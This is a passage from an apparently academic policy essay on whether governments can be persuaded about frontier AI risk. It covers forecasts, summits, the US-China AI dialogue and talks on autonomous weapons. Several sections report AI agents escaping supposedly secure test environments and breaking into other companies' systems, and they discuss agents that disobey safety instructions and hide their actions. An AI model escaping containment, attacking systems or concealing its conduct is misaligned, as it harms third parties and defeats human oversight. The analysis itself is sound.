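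Arguments had the least effect on the countries that had the most to lose. According to Salon (2001), the Pentagon and Republican senators led by Jesse Helms insisted that no international tribunal should claim jurisdiction over American soldiers or officials. They would have accepted a court that the United States could control through the Security Council. Other delegations replied that this would not be universal justice. Their argument was strong, but it gave the Pentagon no reason to feel safer, and American diplomats in Rome could hardly have accepted it without support at home.

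China also voted against the statute, India abstained, and Russia later signed but never ratified. The like-minded states could have weakened the court further to attract these powers, as they had done for France, but they chose to go ahead without them. The negotiators therefore never had to persuade the governments with the largest armies.

Even the governments that joined may not have agreed on what they were joining. Since 2009 the African Union has repeatedly clashed with the court, mainly over its prosecution of African leaders and the Security Council's power to refer and defer cases, and Burundi left in 2017. Gissel argues that African governments' views have stayed much the same since the 1990s, and that the court turned out to be different from the one they thought they were creating. On her account, the clashes don't show that these governments were persuaded in the 1990s and later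 changed their minds. In 2000, Ghana's delegate said that his country had accepted some worrying compromises in Rome so that as many states as possible would support the court.

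## Is frontier AI risk new and uncertain in the way the theory requires?

The campaign for a criminal court had the most success with governments that had not yet worked out a position. Many governments are probably in that situation on frontier AI risk, which means severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. ChatGPT, which made such systems famous, appeared only in November 2022. But Checkel's conditions concern what officials believe and want, and officials can apply existing beliefs to a new subject.

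### What the experts disagree about

Governments have asked for information. Those at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, commissioned a regular scientific review, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the latest edition. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

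| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on a computer, but struggle to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks that take people a month | The steady growth of computing power on chips |
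| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible, so ministers who want to wait and those who want emergency laws can both cite them. They call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

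Forecasters disagree about dates as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a related milestone much sooner. This is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts its arrival in mid-2027 if progress continues at three-quarters of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

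The gap of more than twenty years between these dates overstates the disagreement, because the forecasts are for different milestones. The institute's AGI has to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, whereas an automated coder only has to write software. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody slows development, and the group's members differ. One gives the automated coder only a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030.

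Much of the remaining gap depends on whether AI will speed up AI research. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20 per cent chance that six years' worth of recent progress would soon take only two years, while skilled general forecasters gave an 8 per cent chance.

New evidence could settle some of this fairly soon. The AI Futures Project's simplest model starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. One forecaster assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months and that an automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20:

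months until arrival = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (uplift today − 1))

His own estimate of today's uplift is 2, which gives 21 months. Staff at the AI company Anthropic put it at about 4 in an internal survey, which would give 13 months. He treats 1.04, the low end of the results from an experiment by the research organisation METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would give 44 months. The result therefore varies by about two and a half years because today's uplift is uncertain. Better experiments on working programmers could narrow that range, although the companies control most of the access.

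A stall in AI progress looks less likely now than it did when Bengio and colleagues wrote. METR also measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. Bengio and colleagues put this at about 30 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months. In May 2026 METR reported just over three hours for a new model, an increase that should have taken about a year and a half at that pace. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its tasks in between.

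The panel's experts had just predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, so they too may be underestimating the pace. They change their minds slowly. Over nine months, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. People who publish personal forecasts seem to revise them more readily, and in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, in 2025 they mostly moved their AGI dates later, and in early 2026 everyone who changed a forecast moved it earlier. A persuader who relies on a current forecast may later have to explain why it changed.

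Asking more experts would not remove the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

It will be harder to settle whether the misbehaviour of today's systems could grow into a serious loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the review, notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Researchers can study deception and resistance to shutdown in laboratories, but Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to tell how these would develop in more capable systems. The most convincing evidence might come only from systems that can already cause serious harm. Experiments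 also cannot determine how much risk a country should accept.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition of uncertainty about facts, at least for now. Officials therefore have a reason to listen, but they can also defensibly ask for another report before acting.

### Unsure of the danger, sure of the benefits

Governments speak about the benefits of AI with much more confidence. On 19 November 2026 US President Donald Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He argues against restrictions on the grounds that the United States leads the world in AI, which is creating prosperity, and that rules would stifle it. In September he had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed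 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Reports of the Shenzhen speech differ on what kind of regulation Trump opposed. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports "globalist regulation", and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* also reports "globalist", but Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports "robust regulation". If he said "globalist", he may mainly object to other countries writing the rules. An argument for American rules would then be more likely to persuade him than an argument for a treaty.

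Chinese President Xi Jinping told the same forum that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he told Trump the same day that their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In July he had called for shared rules and technical standards.

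China's speeches don't let us tell whether it supports common rules because it fears the technology or because such rules suit a country that is behind. They may restrain the leader and give China a say in the standards. The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about four months behind on one index and suspects that the real gap is larger.

The European Union presents safety and growth as parts of one policy. Its AI Act of 2024 aims to promote the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The preamble mentions problems of control among the risks from the most capable models. But in February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. That November the Commission proposed giving companies more time to meet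 some of the Act's requirements.

Britain's reasoning is similar, with more emphasis on science. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote in a foreword to the international review that a shared understanding of what AI can do would build trust, encourage adoption and help bring prosperity, which would make safety research partly a way to get people to use AI.

All four seem sure that they want AI, but they are uncertain about how dangerous it is and what their rivals will do. A simple model shows why better evidence of danger might not change their policies.

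Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI disaster would cost a government 1,000. Slowing down its own companies would cost it 60 in income and influence and would reduce the chance of disaster by only a fifth, because its rival would carry on. If both countries slowed down, the cost to each would be 20, since neither would fall behind, and the chance of disaster would fall by four-fifths. If p is the chance of disaster when nobody slows down, the government will:

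- slow down alone if 0.2 × p × 1,000 > 60, which means p > 0.30;
- want both to slow down if 0.8 × p × 1,000 > 20, which means p > 0.025.

If scientists persuade a government to raise its estimate of p from 5 to 20 per cent, its policy stays the same. It already wanted a joint slowdown, and it still won't act alone. It needs a reason to believe that its rival would keep an agreement, and the rival's promises are weak evidence of that. Arguing about the danger itself is useful mainly with a government whose estimate is below 2.5 per cent or close to the point where it would act alone.

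Describing American policy in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A government might talk this way if it worried both about an accident and about losing to the other country.

Governments are less sure of their interests when it comes to systems more capable than people. The United States and China don't even use the same name for what they are discussing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their official statements, in which the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese version to an "AI Dialogue." The White House uses its term for AI in general, so the term doesn't show that it has a policy on machines that outperform everyone. BigGo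 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the two presidents discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, but other reports don't confirm this.

A government that says it wants prosperity has also not yet had to say whose. Bengio and colleagues cite some economists who think wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. A country might then become richer while most of its voters became poorer. An argument about whose prosperity matters could change the government's goals without any new facts about accidents.

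The theory requires governments to be unsure of their interests. The US and China don't meet this condition on their broad aims, and the EU and the UK barely do. All four are probably unsure what they would want from machines more capable than people, but they can still put off deciding.

### Novices with old rivalries

Few senior officials have long experience of frontier AI. Bessent, who speaks for the United States on its AI talks with China, made his career running a hedge fund. Ashwini Vaishnaw, who wrote the Indian foreword to the international review, is also India's minister for railways and for broadcasting. Officials like them should be fairly easy to teach about the technical facts, provided they realise how much they don't know. But Vivalt and Coville found that officials with little experience of development programmes were more certain about them than the specialists were.

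But officials also see AI as part of a contest between states, and their governments have had policies on that contest for years. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT appeared. On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to such chips, and China objected.

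The same official can therefore be a novice on one claim and a veteran on another. A Treasury secretary who hears that AI agents sometimes hide what they are doing has few beliefs that contradict it. If the speaker then says that the United States should give up part of its lead, the secretary has to weigh that against years of briefings about China. When persuaders put both claims into one argument, officials may reject the first because of the second.

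People also apply old beliefs to AI through analogies. Trump calls AI the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution, and the country that industrialised first became the richest and most powerful in the world. In that comparison, accidents are something to manage along the way. People can draw a similar lesson from the internet, because the US government left it largely to private companies in the 1990s and the United States became home to the biggest of them. US Vice President JD Vance reasoned similarly in Paris in 2025, when he warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off.

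Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes the danger more vivid, but it has drawbacks. Press coverage likened the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents to a nuclear hotline. This suggests two rivals managing a dangerous technology that neither will give up, with little role for other countries or the companies that build the systems. It also suggests that the main risk is a misunderstanding between leaders, whereas an AI agent might cause harm that no leader ordered.

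Nuclear accidents may be a closer parallel. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. Governments could sign it without changing their views on nuclear power.

Aviation is probably the most useful comparison for persuading a government that cares about leadership, because the United States built a large aircraft industry under strict safety rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 with 40 experts, also looks to aviation for methods such as incident reporting, but one member warns that these may not be enough for more capable agents.

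The novice condition is more plausible for countries without leading AI companies. Bengio and colleagues report that under 10 per cent of people use AI in many lower-income economies, so officials there have had less reason to form a view. These countries resemble the undecided majority before the Rome conference, but they still have interests. In his foreword, Vaishnaw ties safety to inclusion and asks for fair access to computing power and data. A government that wants this access may not welcome an argument for tighter control.

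Most officials have little experience with how frontier AI systems behave, but most have long experience judging the value of technological leadership. In the United States and China, the value of leadership matters more to policy than how the systems behave.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Checkel also expects officials to become more open after a crisis or a clear policy failure. One seemed to occur in the summer of 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American companies, had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broken into other companies' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July while OpenAI was evaluating them.

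Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable systems, but chose not to publish it. In September it signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and agreed with China on the incident channel. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

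This is a lot of activity for four months, and the incidents probably made some of it more urgent, but it is much less clear that they changed what the leaders believed. Xi's call to keep AI under human control may not be a response to the agents that escaped, because China's government had used almost the same words in an official initiative in October 2023. The understanding about military decisions also has a precedent, since Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader, but it extends a principle China had already accepted.

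China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. Trump acknowledged risks there but opposed outside control as firmly as his administration had before the incidents. The American position has changed most on practical cooperation. Exchanging test methods and agreeing to warn a rival are new strategies for the same goal of staying ahead.

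Officials could also fit the incidents into what they already believed, because the evidence allows two readings. The default interpretation in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards lag behind capabilities. The panel worries more that agents may acquire their own aims from current training methods, then deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they did.

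An official who believes the first reading will want better test security but can leave the rest of his AI policy as it is. He would expect a capable agent to escape a badly secured test however its developers had trained it, so he learns nothing about training from the breach. An official who already feared that training produces unwanted goals will see the same breach as confirmation.

Counting how often agents attempt breaches could help separate the two readings. A fall in successful breaches would not be enough, because good security should reduce them under either reading. If agents in well-secured tests kept trying to get out despite clear instructions, and hid their attempts, bad security alone could not explain their behavior. Companies would have to report failed attempts too, but they have an obvious reason not to.

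The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the international review. In February, he and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of losing control. In September, he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The change seems to show experts learning from the incidents, but it partly reflects different definitions. The review reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it, while the panel uses the term when humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The panel also doesn't predict a severe loss of control. A sceptical official could accept both documents and still think little had changed.

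It is also unclear whose policy failed. If a government had run the tests, it would have had to explain the breach to its legislature. Here the company was at fault in the first instance, so officials who had left safety largely to the companies could blame its engineers. People also stopped the agents, so a confident minister can say that the system worked.

The incidents therefore only partly meet the crisis condition. They got attention and probably helped to produce new channels for warnings, but the public record gives no good reason to think they changed what any major government wants. Private papers might show otherwise. The public evidence would be more convincing if a government accepted a limit that it had previously rejected and that required it to give something up.

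### Is the period of openness over?

Someone who thinks there never was such a period can point to the dates. China's plan and the American chip controls came before most officials had heard of frontier AI risk, so the two governments that matter most had already decided what AI was for before anyone could argue with them about its dangers. On this account, the warnings of 2023 led to declarations because declarations didn't threaten either government's strategy.

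It can also be argued that governments were open to persuasion but are becoming less so. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, and their owners, suppliers and workers will resist anything that makes the investment worthless. Leaders are also committing themselves in public. After Trump told presidents and prime ministers that "we won't allow that to happen", agreeing to international rules later would look like a retreat. Other countries are choosing partners too. In November 2026 Britain and India joined the United States and seven others in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The declaration doesn't stop them from supporting safety rules, but their officials now have an alliance to consider when Washington objects.

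Governments may still be open to persuasion, partly because they have no settled policy on AI systems more capable than people. They have also begun to discuss testing and warnings with rivals. Expert opinion is still changing, and the incidents gave officials something concrete to ask about.

Each case seems right about a different group. The United States and China have probably not been open to persuasion about whether to seek leadership in AI since diplomats began discussing the risk. Countries such as Britain and India had more freedom to choose but are losing some of it. Even the two leading powers still seem willing to learn how AI systems behave and how to test them, and the incidents may have made them more willing.

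An election could reopen a question even when argument can't. After voters replaced the governments in Britain in 1997 and Germany in 1998, Britain soon changed its policy on the criminal court and Germany changed its policy on citizenship. Trump's party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections of November 2026, although the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo told the Global Times that this had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. The next US president takes office in January 2029. If the AI Futures Project's faster forecasts are right, automated coders will arrive before then, and the people who must be persuaded are already in office. If AGI takes until 2050, as the median expert on the other panel expects, most of the officials who will face it have yet to form a view.

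## Do the forums and speakers of AI diplomacy favour persuasion?

To persuade officials who are still open to argument about AI, someone they trust has to make the case in a meeting they attend. Governments and scientists now discuss advanced AI in several kinds of forum, which differ in most of the features that matter for persuasion. The table covers these forums and the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which have run much longer than the others.

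| Forum | Size | Publicity | Delegates' instructions | Shared norms | Link to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | From 28 countries to more than 80, plus companies | High | Strong | Few, and each host changes the theme | Weak: voluntary declarations |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Private drafting, public reports | None | Scientific standards of evidence | Indirect: it informs governments |
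| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | High | Strong | General UN principles, little specific to AI | Weak: a summary by the co-chairs |
| US-China dialogue | Two delegations | Low | Strong, but from the top | Few | Strong |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | A few dozen scientists | Private talks, public statements | None | Scientific training and a shared worry about extreme risks | Weak: through members' contacts |
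| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 member states | Fairly high | Strong | The laws of war | Strong, but any member can block |

Persuasion should be easiest in the forums with the least power. Researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, can change their minds in private without asking a ministry, but they can't commit their governments to anything. US and Chinese officials can make commitments for their governments, but they arrive with instructions and negotiate tariffs on the same trip.

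### What the forums have produced

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to name the level of risk they would not accept. Around 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries and organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about access and economic growth.

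The number of signatories roughly tripled while the hosts put less about danger into the texts. Governments probably signed because the hosts found wording they could accept without giving anything up, rather than because the summits persuaded them. The Seoul promises may matter more because they are specific enough for critics to hold a company to the limit it published, though that would be rhetorical entrapment rather than persuasion.

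The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue together in August 2025. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats said the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel has since published its brief on loss of control. The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and asked the co-chairs for a summary. This format spares governments a fight over wording but also lets them ignore the result.

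The unofficial scientists' dialogues began in England in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing the next March, participants proposed "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. They are doing roughly what the Pugwash scientists did on missile defence, but it is hard to tell whether they have influenced either government. For example, China's official statements already mentioned human control before the Beijing meeting.

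The US-China dialogue also began before it was announced in September 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, reports that the two countries' economic and trade teams discussed AI again shortly before the September summit. The White House then announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the White House didn't specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would trigger it.

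A working US-China channel for AI incidents would need a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably have to employ technical staff to handle the reports. Other analysts suggest limiting the channel to incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

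The main exchange since October was the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. It lasted an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they also had to cover farm trade, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. That left little time to reason at length about AI. Bessent announced that humans would stay involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

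It is also unclear what the two presidents meant by human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death") asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the whole operation is enough, both armies could probably carry on as they are. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

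On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or dates. The two men planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Trump has also claimed one success in persuading Xi, saying that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If the White House can describe a polite reply about a name as agreement, its account of what Xi accepted on military AI also needs some caution.

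### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that campaigners left in order to ban landmines. In 2016 governments handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, most of its members are diplomats, military officers and lawyers who follow their governments' instructions.

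The talks had some of the conditions for persuasion. The technology was new, the delegates met for years, and they could appeal to the laws of war, which all of them claimed to accept. From 2024 the Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each round, so delegates argued about specific wording. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was good enough to start negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 had said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

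The group adopted a report that month. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the report's contents, including a description of the weapons and the principle that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. It also lists the topics removed at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others: ethics, the design and development of weapons, and whether a weapon is predictable and reliable. The last topic matters because the Red Cross objects to autonomous weapons partly for their unpredictability.

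In November, the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

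On 21 November the conference agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will later recommend whether it should be. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark complains that governments have decided it is enough to keep talking.

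The growth from 42 countries to more than 70 in a year is weak evidence of persuasion, because it measures only willingness to endorse one text in one forum, and many of the newcomers probably wanted rules already. In November 2023, 164 governments voted in a General Assembly committee for the first resolution on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 voted in the same committee for a stronger one that called for negotiations. Supporters therefore became more ambitious without growing in number.

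Years of discussion seem to have helped governments agree on what they were talking about and how existing law applied. But the discussions didn't convince the countries that expect to gain most from the weapons, and because the convention works by consensus, any one of those countries can block an agreement that the convinced delegates support. Campaigners could move the talks elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines, but the main producers would probably stay out of the resulting treaty, as they did then.

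The same week, the White House presented human control of military AI as a major achievement of Trump's trip. The two American positions are compatible, because a commander can approve a major operation and still send weapons that choose their own targets. They also suggest that Washington will accept a principle more readily when it is unwritten and involves only one other country.

The precedent may be too pessimistic a guide to frontier AI as a whole. A country that owns an autonomous weapon has a reason to resist limits because the weapon, if it works properly, harms the enemy, whereas an AI system that escapes control might harm its owner first. Governments should be easier to convince about that danger, although they can deal with some of it at home, without a treaty.

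### Whom Washington and Beijing believe

Independent scientists should be good persuaders because they have recognised knowledge and usually no product to sell. Bengio is the obvious example, but he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. An official who dislikes that policy can dismiss his science as campaigning, a common problem for experts who share a political aim. His UN position probably doesn't help him in Washington either, given how the United States voted on the panel. American military testers might be more convincing there, even if they reported the same results.

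China has at least one scientist who is an insider at home and respected abroad. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work, and Yao has helped convene the unofficial dialogues. He could play the part that Soviet weapons scientists played on missile defence, though it is not publicly known whether he has done so.

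It is harder to name anyone with that position in Washington, partly because the administration has no single view. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. If either argued for cooperation on safety, the other's allies might suspect that his real concern was chips. Bessent may be the better messenger, because an official known for distrusting China has less need to show that he is tough on it when he calls for talks.

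Government AI institutes have a different advantage: they test models by methods others can examine. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names probably made the institutes more acceptable to ministers who associated safety with regulation.

The institutes look much less neutral abroad. In September 2025 the American centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones. The tests may have been sound, but a Chinese official would wonder whether an American agency would have published the results if the Chinese models had done better. Institutes from both countries could reduce this suspicion by agreeing on a test and then running it separately on the same openly available model. They would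 at least learn whether they disagreed about the method or the result. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could lead to something like this.

Company heads know the most about the newest systems and have the most obvious interest in them. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of machines a thousand times more capable than people. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed. She already wanted a pause, so her reaction isn't evidence that he persuaded her.

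A company can benefit from warning about its own product, even though the warning sounds like a statement against interest. It signals to investors that the product is powerful, and it may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators. Beijing has another reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued both that AI is dangerous and that the United States should deny China advanced chips.

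What a company gives up is better evidence of its beliefs than what it says. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from public release so that hackers couldn't exploit it, which must have cost it some sales. That May, Bessent said the planned talks with China were meant to keep such models away from "non-state actors", TAG24 reports. Mythos may well have influenced him, although someone in his position would worry about hackers anyway.

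Officials of a rival state are the least neutral speakers. In one interview, according to AsiaOne, Bessent says that Chinese models are "dangerous", that attackers already use them, and that American companies must stay ahead. A Chinese listener can easily suspect that the warning is meant to help those companies. Washington has the same suspicion about China's call for shared rules, that it serves China's own interests.

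Rivals are more believable when they report something embarrassing. If China told the United States that one of its own AI agents had escaped, American officials would have little reason to think it was lying. This may be the incident channel's most useful feature, because each admission would make the next warning more credible. But this would work only if neither side exploited what it heard. Triolo similarly says that the channel's survival depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

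Trade teams have handled much of the US-China contact on AI. They meet often and answer to their presidents, so an argument that convinces them can reach the presidents quickly. But they know more about tariffs than about AI, and they may trade a concession on one for something on the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks that leaving disputes such as chip exports to separate meetings could improve the atmosphere. Separate meetings would also make it easier to tell afterwards whether anyone had been convinced.

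### Did anyone persuade Trump?

Between September and November 2026, the US president went from rejecting AI guardrails to announcing some with China. This change is a good case for applying the tests of persuasion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Mid-September | Trump rejects new guardrails for AI |
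| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 29 September | Trump signs a voluntary accord with six companies and vows never to "stifle" AI |
| 3–4 November | Midterm elections and their results |
| 19 November | Trump tells the APEC summit that he opposes "globalist regulation" |
| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China |
| 3 December | Officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord |

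Trump's position appears to have changed less than the headlines suggested. He had agreed to the dialogue in May, so the September announcement carried out an existing plan rather than reversing what he had said ten days earlier. When he rejected new rules, he also said that the authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab48. He has consistently opposed binding limits on American companies, and neither the accord nor the dialogue contains any.

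The word "guardrails" is new, though, and so is one of his reasons. He told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". That is a concern about the technology itself, whereas he had previously talked mainly about staying ahead. The remark might reflect a changed belief, but it might also be a joke, and the day before he had told a summit that he would allow nothing that could "control or stifle" AI.

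The incidents may have changed the agenda of the talks between the two countries. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Before the September summit he also mentioned agents that get out of control, according to Arab48, and the governments added a channel for incidents. But the incidents can't explain why the two countries agreed to talk, because the agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the presidents met in Beijing.

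An incident may affect policy by teaching officials that AI systems are less controllable than they thought, or simply by embarrassing them until they do something visible. Only the first involves a change of belief. By November, growing technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, so incidents clearly had political consequences. Officials who are mainly reacting to those consequences should lose interest when news coverage fades, while officials who have learned something should also want to hear about failed escapes that harmed nobody.

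Industry requests are a good explanation for the accord. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government that would also protect companies from state laws. The accord is voluntary too, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire them by the end of December 2026, and to "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. These terms suit companies that want to avoid stricter rules. This explanation works less well for the dialogue with China, which gives the companies little.

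Public pressure probably played some part, but it doesn't explain everything Trump did. Voters from both parties showed at the midterms that they opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. After the election, Trump kept urging communities to accept them and asked only that companies pay more. If he had been following voters, he would more likely have given way on data centres, which they could see from their homes, than on talks with China.

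All these steps were cheap for him, which is why they reveal so little. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 per cent belief that someone persuaded Trump that AI is dangerous. If persuaded, he would have agreed to a dialogue and a voluntary accord with a probability of 90 per cent. If he was only reacting to embarrassment, companies or voters, he would still have done so with a probability of 70 per cent. The observer's belief should rise to:

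(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24

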